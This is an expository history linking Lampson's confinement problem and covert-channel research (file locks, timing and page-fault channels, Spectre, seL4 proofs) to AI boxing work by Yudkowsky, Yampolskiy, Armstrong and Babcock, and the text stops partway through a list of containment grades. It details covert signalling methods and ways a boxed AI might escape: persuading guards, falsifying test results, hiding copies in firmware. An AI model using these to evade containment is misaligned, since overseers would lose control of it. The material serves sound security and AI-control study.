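# Lampson's Confinement Problem and Its Place in the History of AI Boxing

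## Lampson's 1973 note: the problem, the leaks and the rules

The confinement problem in computer security is how to run a program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, named the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). The three-page note appeared in the October issue of *Communications of the ACM*. It lists ways a program can leak information and gives some rules for stopping the leaks, without theorems or experiments.

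An AI box is an isolated computer system in which an AI runs with tightly restricted inputs and outputs. Writers on AI boxing read Lampson's note about time-sharing computers because their AI, like Lampson's program, is useless unless it can return a result. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, adapted Lampson's term to name an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem". *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats AI boxing, AI containment and AI confinement as synonyms.

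A time-sharing computer serves many users at once by switching rapidly among their programs. The users share the processor, the memory, the disks and the supervisor, which is Lampson's word for the operating system that runs the programs and enforces the rules on them. Security had once meant keeping the machine in a separate room. Lampson said in Microsoft's *Perspectives on Security (slides)* (2015) that time-sharing forced a choice between isolation and sharing. He had spent the second half of the 1960s building such systems at Berkeley. He told Brock (2023), in *Oral History of Butler Lampson*, that several rival systems let users program only in BASIC because a program in machine language could overwrite the system and crash it.

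By 1973 Lampson thought designers knew well enough how to keep a program from accessing data without permission. The confinement problem arises when someone gives a program the data and this protection no longer applies.

Military engineers had met the confinement problem before Lampson named it. Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organisation, asked the security engineer Roger Schell whether Lampson's note was an example of researchers preparing for a threat a decade or two ahead. Schell largely agreed but dated the concern earlier. He recalls in *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research* (Muehlhauser, 2014) that the armed forces already spoke of "multilevel" security, meaning one machine that holds highly sensitive secrets and also serves users who may not see them. In Schell's account, Lampson contributed a term and a bit of a taxonomy.

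### The customer, the service and the owner

Lampson's setting is commercial. The customer is a program with private data, and it calls the service, an untrusted program supplied by someone else, the owner. Suppose the service computes income tax. The customer passes in a salary and some medical expenses, and the service returns the tax due and a bill. The owner must get a copy of the bill but not the salary.

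Even a service that touches only what the customer handed over can do harm by doing the job badly or by leaking the data to the service's owner. Lampson saw no general technical cure for bad work short of certifying the program, but a customer who receives a wrong tax return can use it as evidence when claiming compensation. A leak leaves no such evidence, because the return is correct and the bill looks ordinary. Complaints and refunds can therefore do little to discourage leaks, so they have to be prevented, and Lampson saw "some hope for technical safeguards" that would do this.

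Lampson required the method to work on any program, including one written to steal. But he did not promise that every program would still run, so a service that tries to escape may get stuck.

### The leaks, numbered 0 to 6

In leak 0, the service keeps the salary figure in its own memory until its owner calls it, then returns the figure to him. In leak 1, the service writes the data into a permanent file in the owner's directory, where he can collect it later. In leak 2, the service writes the data into a temporary file and gives its owner permission to read it. The supervisor cannot reasonably forbid temporary files, because programs need them. If the owner checks often enough, he can copy the data before the service finishes and the file disappears. In leak 3, the service sends a message to a process that the owner controls, using the system's facility for communication between programs.

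Leak 4 is the bill. Suppose the service may charge any amount from $10.00 to $20.23. In whole cents that makes 1,024 possible bills, so each bill can carry log₂(1,024) = 10 bits, as much as ten yes-or-no answers. The service's author only has to decide that the cents above $10.00 stand for the customer's salary in thousands. A customer who earns $83,000 then gets a bill for $10.83. Over 1,000 jobs the bills can carry up to 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters of plain text.

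Those 10 bits are the channel's capacity, the most information it can carry reliably, measured in bits per use or bits per second. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives the general upper limit on what an owner can recover as the capacity multiplied by the number of messages. Lampson observed that restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. With 16 permitted prices, for instance, each bill carries log₂(16) = 4 bits, and the 1,000 jobs carry at most 4,000 bits. Eliminating the leak takes more drastic measures. If the owner pays for the computer time that the service uses, the service can also signal through the amount of time. Lampson's remedy is to make the customer pay for it.

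Lampson credits the last two leaks to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. They are the least obvious on the list.

#### Leak 5: file locks

Some systems refuse to let one program write a file while another has it open for reading. A program that fails to open a file for writing can therefore learn that another program is using it. A service can use this to signal to its owner by keeping a file open for 1 and closed for 0. It only needs permission to read some files that its owner can write.

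Three files are enough to send a stream of bits. Lampson calls them data, sendclock and receiveclock. The first holds the bit, and the two clocks signal when each side is ready. The table shows how the service sends a single 1 to a program that the owner runs at the same time. All three files start closed, and the last three columns give their state after each step.

| Step | Who acts | Action | data | sendclock | receiveclock |
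|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Service | Opens data to signal a 1, then opens sendclock | open | open | closed |
| 2 | Owner's program | Finds sendclock open; tries to open data, fails and records a 1; opens receiveclock | open | open | open |
| 3 | Service | Finds receiveclock open; closes sendclock | open | closed | open |
| 4 | Owner's program | Finds sendclock closed; closes receiveclock | open | closed | closed |
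| 5 | Service | Finds receiveclock closed; can start on the next bit | open | closed | closed |

To send a 0, the service leaves data closed in step 1. The owner's program then succeeds in opening it in step 2, records a 0 and closes the file again. The clocks let the owner's program tell one long 1 from two 1s in a row, so the bits arrive intact however unevenly the supervisor schedules the two programs, provided nobody else touches the files. The service sends the bits without writing anything, only by opening and closing files it is allowed to read.

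#### Leak 6: system load

In leak 6, the service sends information without using files. It varies its mix of computing and input/output, or the rate at which it makes the supervisor fetch pages of memory from disk, and a program belonging to the service's owner detects the changes by monitoring the system's performance. Other users add noise to this channel, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can still transmit the information reliably, however small the effect on performance, as long as it is not zero.

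In an invented example, the owner's program takes 100 readings a second, and each reading gives the wrong bit 45 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If the service holds the same bit for 1,001 readings and the owner takes the majority, he gets it wrong less than once in a thousand times. This takes about ten seconds per bit, and better codes are faster. A channel that flips each bit with probability p has a capacity of 1 − H(p) bits per use, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). At p = 0.45 this is about 0.0072 bits per reading, or 0.72 bits per second, so a service that ran all day could leak about 62,000 bits. Lampson gave no figures and said only that the rate might be very low.

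### The rules, and why each needed another

Lampson's first requirement, that a confined program have no memory from one call to the next, prevents leak 0. He thought most systems made this easy to enforce. In the programming language ALGOL, for example, a procedure meets the requirement if it has no "own" variables, which keep their values between calls, and refers to no global variables.

A program without memory can still pass data along while it runs, so the next rule, *total isolation*, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. This is enough to ensure confinement, but Lampson calls it impractical. The supervisor is also a program, and a program on a shared machine can hardly run without it. The file locks show that innocent-looking calls to the supervisor can leak data. Banning explicit calls would not be enough either, because input, output, paging and switching between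 users all involve the supervisor whether or not the program calls it.

*Transitivity* relaxes the ban by letting a confined program call other programs, provided that any the customer does not trust are also confined. Lampson treats confinement as a constraint on a particular run of a program, so the customer can extend it to whatever the service calls. The supervisor is the exception because no higher-level program can confine it. The customer has to trust it not to leak the data or help the service leak it.

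Lampson introduced the transitivity rule because total isolation was too restrictive, and later summaries can lose this sequence. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists both rules side by side among the minimum requirements for confining an AI, though a program that obeyed total isolation would make no calls for transitivity to govern.

Trusting the supervisor shifts the work to the people who write it. Leaks 5 and 6 both pass through a supervisor that is working exactly as its authors intended. Those authors must therefore find every channel and block it, and to organise the search Lampson sorts channels into three kinds:

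- Storage channels are places, maintained by the supervisor, that the service can write and an unconfined program can read, at once or later. He counts the file locks here, along with ordinary files and messages.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that belong to the service's job, such as the bill.
- Covert channels are paths that nobody intended for information at all, such as the load on the system. (Later writers use the term more widely and would include the file locks.)

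Lampson considers leaks through storage manageable. To stop the file-lock leak, the supervisor can make a copy whenever a program tries to write a file that the service is reading. The service keeps reading the copy, while the owner's program can always open the original and therefore reads a 0 every time. The harder part is recognizing that a lock is a form of storage.

Lampson proposes *masking* for the legitimate and covert channels, which means that the caller must determine everything the confined program puts into them. He admits that this looks absurd for the bill, because the customer would be setting the price. His model is the industrial purchase order. The vendor publishes its terms, the customer works out the charge from them, and the service may reject the call. Because the customer computes the amount, the owner learns nothing from it that the customer did not choose to reveal.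 A rejection might still leak a bit if the service sees the data before deciding and the owner learns the outcome, a case Lampson does not discuss.

To mask the system load, a customer can specify how much processor time and disk traffic the service should appear to use, but cannot make it comply. The last rule, *enforcement*, therefore requires the supervisor to hold the program to the customer's specification, if necessary by slowing it down or generating spurious disk references. If the specification calls for ten minutes of steady activity, the job takes ten minutes even when the answer is ready after two.

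Lampson calls this conceptually straightforward but warns that it may take a lot of resources. For a customer who can tolerate some leakage, he suggests a less demanding alternative: bounding the capacity of the covert channels. In the invented load channel above, a supervisor that added enough noise to make each reading wrong 49 per cent of the time would cut the capacity from 0.72 bits per second to about 0.03, or from 62,000 bits a day to roughly 2,500. The customer would then have to judge whether that much leakage is acceptable for the data in question.

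### An argument from examples

Lampson makes modest claims for his reasoning. In the abstract he says his necessary conditions are "informally justified", and in the body he refers to a "plausibility argument".

Lampson's examples are strong evidence that access rules alone cannot keep data in, because each describes a way to get data out, and one that works is enough to prove the point. It is clear without a formal proof, for instance, that the three files transmit a bit. The examples are much weaker evidence that a supervisor can be trustworthy, since finding and closing any number of channels cannot show that none is left.

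Lampson writes that the number of possible channels through a supervisor is "surprisingly large" "but certainly not infinite", and that the task is to list them all and block each one. In the next sentence he concedes that there is "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. His examples illustrate the full range of leaks he has been able to think of, and for the sake of the argument he assumes they are sufficient.

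The two positions are consistent only if the result is conditional, meaning that the rules close every channel if the supervisor's designers have found them all. Lampson doubts that anybody could rigorously establish that they have. Masking has the same gap, because a caller can specify what goes into a channel only after somebody has noticed the channel. Lampson's own list shows how easily one can be missed, since its two subtlest entries came from Fraser, a colleague at another laboratory. A supervisor designed without Fraser's examples could have satisfied every rule as its designers understood it and still leaked information.

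Schroeder de Witt reads Lampson as suspecting that guaranteed confinement may be routinely impossible in even moderately complicated systems. Lampson's note is more optimistic than that. It argues that a trustworthy supervisor is possible and ends with principles that he thinks "it might be feasible to implement". He doubts that the list of leaks can be proved complete, though the difference may matter little to a customer who wants a guarantee.

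Lampson had already seen how much depends on a complete specification. On the Cal system, an operating system project at Berkeley, he and Howard Sturgis had tried to restrict each program to the parts of the machine's state that it needed. The scheme required a clearer idea of those needs than people usually have, he told Brock, and he came to regard it as "a bust". The Cal designers had to list what a program should be able to access, whereas confinement requires a list of every effect that one program can have on another, including effects that nobody designed, which are the majority.

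Bounding capacity depends on the same list of channels. A customer who adds up the limits for the bill and the system load knows the most that can escape through those two channels, but has no figure for a channel that nobody has found.

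## What computer scientists later proved and measured about confinement

Lampson had described leaks one at a time. In 1975 Steven Lipner of the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor to the US military, proposed closing the storage channels with one general policy. The supervisor gives every program and every stored object a security level. A program may read only objects at or below its own level and write only to objects at or above it. These rules come from a formal model by two of Lipner's colleagues, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who called the rule about writing the "star property".

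In Lampson's tax example, the customer would mark the salary secret and run the service at the secret level, while the owner's program runs at a lower level. Any file the service writes is then secret too, so the owner's program cannot read it, and nobody has to predict which file the service will use.

Lipner thought that another rule, the "high-water mark", would also work. It gives each new object the level of the most secret object its creator has read. Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, an internal memo at MIT, showed that this rule can itself create a channel. If programs at a lower level can tell that an object exists, the service can send a number by creating that many objects. For example, a service could report a salary of $83,000 by creating 83 secret files, which an owner could count but not open. Saltzer believed the star property avoided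 this problem and suggested renaming it the "confinement property".

Time was harder to deal with. Lipner's reasons, as Shmatikov summarizes them in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, were that any process can estimate the time, by reading a clock or counting the instructions it has executed, and can use up time, by waiting or running for a chosen period. Security levels on files affect neither. According to *The Confinement Problem* by Crowell, Ng and colleagues (2013), Lipner's remedy was to give each process a virtual time that depends only on its own activity, so that a given computation would seem to take equally long whatever other users were doing. This is difficult when programs share a machine's resources, and users can still look at a clock on the wall. Lipner thought the loss of performance would be unreasonable.

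Tom Van Vleck, who worked on Honeywell's Multics time-sharing system, recalls on the history site Multicians that he once doubted timing channels mattered. In about 1976 he told a colleague, Bob Mullen, that they were too slow and noisy to be useful. A few days later Mullen showed him two processes on a busy Multics machine at MIT. Whatever Van Vleck typed into one, the other typed out a few seconds later, with an occasional X in place of a letter. The sending process either read certain pages of a public file or left them alone. The receiving process then timed its own reads of the same pages, since a page already in main memory arrives sooner than one on disk. Both processes did only what the rules allowed. Van Vleck concluded that any resource that programs share dynamically is a channel.

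### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of SRI International, a research institute in California, wanted a definition of security that did not depend on any particular mechanism. In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), they defined one group of users as not interfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

To make this exact, call the users who handle secrets high and the users who must not learn them low. Let *a* be any sequence of actions by any of the users, and let purge_H(*a*) be the same sequence with every high user's action deleted. The system satisfies noninterference if, for every sequence *a* and every low user *l*,

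output(*a*, *l*) = output(purge_H(*a*), *l*)

where output(*a*, *l*) is what *l* sees after the machine has run *a* from its starting state. The word "purge" comes from a later restatement by Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*.

One of Lampson's file locks illustrates the definition. The service is high and the owner's program is low. Let *a* consist of two actions: the service opens a file for reading, then the owner's program tries to open it for writing, which the supervisor refuses. Deleting the service's action leaves only the owner's attempt, which now succeeds. The owner's program receives different outputs in the two cases, so the system fails the definition.

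A single pair of sequences can show that a system is insecure, but a proof of security has to cover every sequence, and there are infinitely many. Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem", which Rushby also proves in his own notation, reduces the work to checks on single steps. The analyst first decides which states of the machine look alike to the owner, and then has to establish that:

- the owner's next action gives the same output in any two states that look alike;
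- two states that look alike still do so after the same action in both;
- an action by the service never changes how the state looks to the owner.

If all of these conditions hold, then by induction no sequence of actions by the service can change what the owner sees. The file lock cannot meet them all. The service can switch the file between open and closed, so the last condition requires those two states to look the same to the owner. But the owner's attempt to write fails in one and succeeds in the other, which violates the first condition. Lampson's remedy of copying the file removes the conflict.

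It may also create a new one. Copying a file takes time, so an owner with a clock might notice that his request takes longer when the service has the file open. The proof catches this only if the analyst counts response time as output. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function contains everything the system reports to a user, and they do not try to describe what users learn in other ways. If the function records only "granted" or "refused", the copying supervisor passes.

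Noninterference is also too strict for Lampson's bill, since the owner is supposed to receive something from the service. Rushby handles such cases with policies that allow information to flow only through a named component. In his example, an encryption controller, messages may pass from the unencrypted side to the network only through the encryption device or through a bypass that carries the address headers. He notes that what those components must do is a separate problem. In the tax example, such a policy could force everything the owner receives to pass through a program that checks bills, but it would not limit how many bits a valid bill can carry.

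### Searching for channels

A proof requires a model of the system, but engineers working with an existing system need to list its channels. *Covert Channel Analysis* (Loepere, 1984) describes how the Multics team made its list. People who knew the system's internals were "sealed in a room", where each proposed ways to misuse its mechanisms and the others harshly criticized the proposals. The team then listed the surviving ideas for testing.

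Richard Kemmerer, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, published a more systematic method in 1983, the shared resource matrix. The analyst gives each attribute of a shared resource a row and each basic operation of the system a column. An R in a cell means that the operation can reveal the attribute, and an M means that it can modify it. Here is a small invented example:

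| Shared attribute | Open a file for reading | Open a file for writing | Request disk space | Read the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the file is in use | R, M | R, M | – | – |
| Whether the disk is full | – | – | R, M | – |
| Time of day | – | – | – | R |

A row is a possible channel if the service can perform an operation marked M and the owner can perform one marked R. The top row is Lampson's file lock. The disk row is a channel that Loepere calls classic, in which the service either fills the disk or leaves a little space, and the owner's program requests space to find out which. Nobody can modify the time of day, so the clock can't carry a message by itself, but it can help a receiver read other channels.

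Mullen's channel is missing from the table because the table has no row for whether a page is in main memory. An analyst who forgot that attribute could fill in every cell correctly and still miss the channel. Crowell and colleagues therefore conclude that Kemmerer's method gives better assurance that the search is complete but does not guarantee it.

Shmatikov reports that an analysis of Secure Xenix, a hardened Unix system, found 140 variables that programs could both see and alter. Of these, 90 were shared and 25 could serve as covert channels.

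Kemmerer also changed the meaning of "covert channel". Lampson had classed file locks as storage channels and called only paths such as system load covert. Kemmerer called a channel overt if it uses objects meant to hold data, such as files and buffers, and covert if it uses anything else. File locks and "device busy" flags therefore became covert, and engineers began to speak of covert storage channels and covert timing channels.

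John Wray, another security researcher, argued that even that division has hard cases. Shmatikov gives an example that needs no clock. The receiver leaves the disk arm at cylinder 150. The sender then reads cylinder 140 to send a 1, or cylinder 160 to send a 0. The receiver requests cylinders 139 and 161 together, and the data from the one nearer the arm arrives first. The arm's position stores the bit, but the receiver learns it from the order in which the data arrives.

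### Measuring the channels that remain

Lampson had suggested limiting a channel's capacity when closing it would take too many resources. The US Department of Defense made this approach quantitative in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. The department first issued the book in August 1983 and adopted it as a standard in December 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*. For the higher security ratings, developers had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the maximum bandwidth of each one they found.

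The thresholds appear in a short chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. The table lists them alongside the time a channel would need to leak a 256-bit encryption key or a megabyte (8 million bits).

| Rate | Meaning in the Orange Book | 256-bit key | One megabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | Bandwidth above this is "high", and a system with secrets should not have such channels | 2.6 seconds | 22 hours |
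| 1 bit per second | Bandwidth below this is acceptable in most applications | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 93 days |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | Above this, the system should be able to audit use of the channel where possible | 43 minutes | 2.5 years |

The department chose 100 bits per second because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it did not think a system should be called secure if secrets could leave it as fast as a terminal could print them. The lower figure was a compromise, since some slow channels were built into the basic design of any such system and reducing them would hurt performance.

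A limit of 1 bit per second protects a large file quite well but hardly protects an encryption key, because a key is so short. The hypothetical load channel in the discussion of Lampson's note carries 0.72 bits per second, which would be acceptable in most applications, yet it could leak more than 240 such keys a day. Anyone who obtains a key can read everything it encrypts, so the number of bits leaked may be a poor guide to the damage.

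Loepere's bulletin shows how the Multics team planned to apply the figures. They would remove or slow any channel faster than 100 bits per second. For channels between 10 and 100 bits per second, they could instead audit attempts to use them, and for those between 1 and 10, they could just document them for the system's administrators. They could remove the full-disk channel, for instance, by giving each process a fixed disk quota, provided the quotas never added up to more than the disk could hold.

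Auditing works only if the signal is unusual. A program that repeatedly asks for space on a full disk looks suspicious in a log. Page faults, the events behind Mullen's channel, happen constantly in normal use, so logging them would not reveal the channel.

The measured rates also depend on how cleverly someone has tried to use the channel. Before Mullen's demonstration, Van Vleck would have estimated the page-fault channel's rate at close to zero.

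### What the seL4 proof covers

By 2013 researchers could prove noninterference for a working operating-system kernel. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a form of this property for the 8,830 lines of C in the seL4 microkernel, a very small kernel that leaves most services to ordinary programs. A computer checked the proof. Like Rushby's policies, this form allows information to flow only along named paths.

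Murray and colleagues proved noninterference for an abstract specification simpler than the C code, then carried the result over to the code. They could do this because an earlier proof, which had taken about 25 person-years, showed that the code does only what the specification allows.

Their assumptions about the attacker are as severe as Lampson's. Every program that runs after startup may be malicious, all of these programs may work together, and the attacker may know the code and configuration of the whole system. The attacker must not learn the private contents of another partition, a section of the machine that the kernel keeps separate.

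The work also uncovered channels. The original scheduler leaked information through its choice of which program to run next, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security*, so the team added one that gives each partition fixed turns. A busy service then cannot take processor time from the owner's program, though time that a partition does not need may go to waste. Murray and colleagues also had to forbid several features between partitions. Experts could have predicted most of these, but some were less obvious. For example, deleting an access right in one partition could have a visible effect in another. The proof covered every channel within the model, which Lampson had doubted any rigorous method could do.

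The model does not include detailed hardware timing. Murray and colleagues describe one timing channel. The kernel ignores interrupts while it handles a request, so a program can delay the next partition's start by making a request just before its own turn ends. It can send a bit by choosing whether to do so. They suggest refusing requests near the end of a turn, but leave the general solution for later because it would reduce performance. The proof also assumes that the hardware works correctly and that devices cannot access memory directly.

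The seL4 developers write in *What the Proofs Assume* that the hardware model is known to miss some channels, and that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute".

### Spectre and protection against timing leaks

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack on a feature that nearly all fast processors share. When a processor reaches a decision in a program, it often guesses the outcome and keeps running the program on that basis. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, and according to its specification nothing has happened.

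Suppose a program checks that a requested position lies inside a list before reading it. The attacker first makes many valid requests, so that the processor predicts the check will succeed, and then asks for a position outside the list, where a secret byte is stored. Acting on its prediction, the processor reads the byte and uses it to choose which of 256 places in memory to fetch next. When the check fails, the processor discards the byte, but the fetched data stays in the cache, a small fast memory. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places, and the fastest one gives the value of the byte.

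Researchers already knew that caches could leak information through timing, but designers had not listed the possibility that instructions with no official effect could choose what went into the cache. *DALC-CT* (2026) notes that Spectre and the related attack Meltdown showed how easily tiny timing differences can leak data even from protected memory. Spectre did not refute the seL4 theorem, which had left timing out. But an evaluator in 2017 with both that proof and a table of measured bandwidths would have found no entry for Spectre in either.

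Much of the later work on processors replaces the open-ended search for channels with a specification of what may leak. *Granite* (2026) gives a method for proving that a processor design meets a "leakage contract", which specifies what each instruction does and which events may affect timing. The proof rules out any timing channel that the contract does not permit. Programmers can then write code in which secrets do not affect those events. Such "constant-time" code is very hard to write, and a compiler can reintroduce timing variations that the programmer removed, so *DALC-CT* analyses traces of the low-level code.

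These methods help an honest program keep a secret from a spy, but Lampson's service works with the spy. It can deliberately make its running time depend on the salary, and if a contract permits some events to affect timing, the service can use those events to signal. To confine the service, the supervisor has to stop the signal from reaching anyone else.

Qian Ge, Gernot Heiser and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Time Protection* (2018). They regard separating programs in memory as a solved problem, but not separating them in time. Their kernel gives each partition its own part of the shared cache, clears the processor's smaller caches when it switches between partitions, and makes each switch take a fixed time. Lampson's enforcement rule had a similar aim.

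Developers have implemented time protection for seL4, but as of November 2025 the proof was unfinished. The existing proof shows that the C code behaves like a more abstract version of the kernel. One remaining difficulty, which Liang (2025) explains in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, is that researchers must also show that the C code touches only memory addresses in the permitted partition. Code can compute the right answer and still touch an address elsewhere. As Sison (2026) illustrates in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, accessing memory changes the state of the cache, so another program can detect the access by timing its own memory accesses. For now, a customer who runs an untrusted program on seL4 has a proof against leaks through the kernel's storage, but the seL4 developers say timing channels "must be dealt with empirically".

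## How writers on AI boxing used the note

While security researchers were finding and measuring Lampson's channels, other writers were asking how to keep a machine smarter than its makers from escaping. They had worked on this question for about 25 years before one of them connected it to Lampson's note. Some had already arrived at similar rules, but that is weak evidence of influence, because anyone trying to seal a computer will think of unplugging it. Citations and borrowed definitions are better evidence, and in the main boxing papers they lead back to Lampson through one author, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville.

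### Boxing before the link to Lampson

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, suggested in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people could confine superhuman machines and still study and use their results safely. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge disagreed, calling confinement "intrinsically impractical" in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He asked readers to imagine being locked at home with only limited data access to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking then takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that within a few such years the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. The advice would reach the masters through the channel they set up to receive it, so they would have no leak to repair.

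Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tried to show the same thing with role-plays, starting in 2002. He played a boxed AI and talked by text for at least two hours with a "gatekeeper", a volunteer who was sure of not letting the AI out. The gatekeeper could win simply by refusing, and Yudkowsky could not offer real-world bribes. Yudkowsky won the first two games. He later played three more for higher stakes, winning one and losing two, and then stopped.

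Yudkowsky never released the transcripts, so nobody can examine the arguments that worked. Five games against volunteers are also weak evidence of how a trained operator would do. Yampolskiy called the experiments unscientific and thought Yudkowsky had designed them to show that confinement was impossible. Babcock and colleagues also cite a 2013 replication in which a player known as Tuxedage reported two wins. They treat these results as informal evidence that the human side of containment is difficult, and they point out that nobody had yet explored countermeasures or the ways an AI might get people to open a container by accident.

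The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), proposed starting advanced AI systems in simulated worlds, where people could study their behavior before giving them any access to the real one. In a fully "leakproof" version, no information would pass in either direction. But watching a simulated world means receiving information from it, so people would have no reason to run a perfectly leakproof one. Lampson had instead rejected total isolation because his service, unlike Chalmers's AI, could hardly run without a supervisor.

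Vinge and Chalmers do not list Lampson in their references, and Yudkowsky's web page about the experiments does not mention him. Vinge uses the word "confinement", but he attributes the proposal to Drexler and explains it with the example of a prisoner. He does not mention supervisors or covert channels.

### Yampolskiy's AI Confinement Problem

In a paper in a journal issue dated January 2012, Yampolskiy used Lampson's problem to try to formalize Chalmers's idea of leakproofing. He defines the AI Confinement Problem as the challenge of restricting an artificially intelligent entity to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside "via legitimate or covert channels" unless a "confinement authority" has authorized the exchange. He counts an AI as having escaped if it gets around this restriction.

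The two terms come from Lampson's classification. Yampolskiy cites the note along with later research on covert channels, and he hoped that computer-security researchers would design confinement protocols for AI and prove them secure.

Yampolskiy's definition differs from Lampson's in two important ways. Lampson wanted to stop a program from sending information to anyone "except its caller", so the program could still tell its caller anything. Yampolskiy makes no exception for the person questioning the AI. He also restricts the exchange of information in both directions, while Lampson was concerned only with what got out.

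The definition depends on the word "authorized". If an AI talks its guards into connecting it to the internet, and those guards are the confinement authority, then they have authorized the exchange and, read literally, the definition does not count it as an escape. Yampolskiy clearly did not intend this. He discusses how an AI might manipulate the people around it, for instance by telling a religious guard about contradictions in his scripture until the guard doubts his beliefs and the purpose of his life. He relies on the protocol to address this danger by limiting what the AI can say.

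The protocol starts with a scale that ranks levels of communication by how much information passes between the AI and people. The scale runs from no communication to unrestricted communication in both directions. Free text is near the top because it leaves room for argument, flattery and threats. Multiple-choice answers are lower down. If experts write four possible answers and the AI picks one, its choice carries 2 bits, and ten such choices carry 20 bits. A 3,000-character page of plain text takes up 24,000 bits.

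Yampolskiy also wants people to ask the AI only "safe questions", which they could have answered without superhuman help, though perhaps much more slowly. The benefit can still be large, for example if a cure arrives decades early. He considers questions that people could never have answered by themselves unsafe, because people would have to act on the answers without being able to judge them.

In a talk on containment, Babcock credits Yampolskiy with this strategy and calls it the strictest possible policy. With only a few bits of output, he says, "there's no room to hide messages or tricks". Lampson reasons the same way about hidden messages in the bill, where a restricted format leaves less room to hide a salary. Babcock's claim is less obviously true of tricks, since a wrong answer to an important question can be very short.

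Other measures would weaken the AI itself. Hot Air's *To avoid doom, humanity must build a prison for dangerous artificial intelligence* (2012), a repost of a news story about the paper, mentions keeping the AI off the internet, slowing its processor and resetting it regularly. Lampson's supervisor might also slow a program down, but only to keep its load on the machine from revealing anything. Yampolskiy would slow the AI to give it less time to think, a direct reply to Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner. He told the reporter he saw a "Catch-22": people cannot fully test their security measures until a superintelligent AI exists, but they need working measures to develop one safely.

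Yampolskiy did not expect confinement to last. In the abstract, he claims only that the protocol "might delay" harm while people benefit from the AI. He later became more pessimistic about control in general. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argued that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. In a 2026 interview with The Great Simplification, he said it had taken him almost a decade to see that the problem might go beyond engineering.

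### Armstrong's Oracle: similar rules, no citation

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, all at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Thinking Inside the Box* in the same year, 2012. The paper is about Oracle AI, a boxed AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Many of its precautions look like Lampson's, but its reference list does not include him.

| Precaution for an Oracle AI | Nearest idea in Lampson's note | How the purpose differs |
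|---|---|---|
| Reset the AI after each answer | Memorylessness | Lampson's rule stops a service from saving data until its owner calls. A reset stops the AI from learning about its questioners over many sessions. |
| Accept only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" | Restricted bills and bounded capacity | Lampson limits what the owner can learn about the customer. Short answers limit what the AI can say to the person who asked. |
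| Seal the hardware physically | Total isolation | Lampson's rule bans calls to other programs. Sealing cuts physical connections but leaves a line open for the answers. |

Most likely, both sides reasoned from the same situation. A program that keeps data between sessions can carry information from one to the next, and a program with a wide output channel can send out a lot of it. Armstrong and his co-authors could have worked this out without reading about time-sharing computers. The difference in purpose also counts against direct borrowing, since in each row Lampson protects the customer's data, while the Oracle's designers protect the customer.

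The precautions also work better together, which the table does not show. An answer of "yes", "no" or "undetermined" carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits. To send a longer message, an AI would have to spread it over many answers and remember how much it had already sent. A reset erases that memory, so the AI would lose its place unless the questions revealed how many came before.

Armstrong and Yampolskiy later combined their work in a book chapter, *Security Solutions for Intelligent and Complex Systems* (2017). It defines an "OAI Confinement Problem", adding Armstrong's Oracle to Yampolskiy's version of Lampson's phrase. The chapter describes Oracles as safer than AIs that act freely in the world, but not particularly safe, because people are still vulnerable to traps and social engineering or may come to depend on the machine. Like Yampolskiy's earlier paper, it offers a protocol that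 might delay the harm.

### Containers for testing

In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy moved the discussion from ideal boxes to software that developers might use. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Developers will want to test such a system before trusting it, but testing a capable enough AI may itself be dangerous. A container therefore has to hold an AI whose abilities and motives nobody yet knows.

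A year later, Babcock and colleagues published guidelines that list what an unsafe AGI might try to do: falsify its test results, acquire more computing resources, hide dormant copies of itself in device firmware, and break into computers on the internet. Disconnecting the machine helps prevent the break-ins but does not protect the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware, so the container also needs barriers on the inside.

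Lampson looked for leaks through a supervisor that worked correctly. Babcock and colleagues could not assume that theirs would, because every major sandboxing or virtualization product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities in the previous two years. They recommend stacking several dissimilar mechanisms, so that one bug does not compromise the whole container, and adding tripwires that shut the AI down if it starts to break through.

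They also sort containment into grades:

- **Light** containment is simple and convenient enough for developers who do not expect to build an AGI. Firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes belong here.
- **Medium** containment adds modest costs, within the same order of magnitude. Examples are specialized hardware, outside supervision in real time, and preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs.
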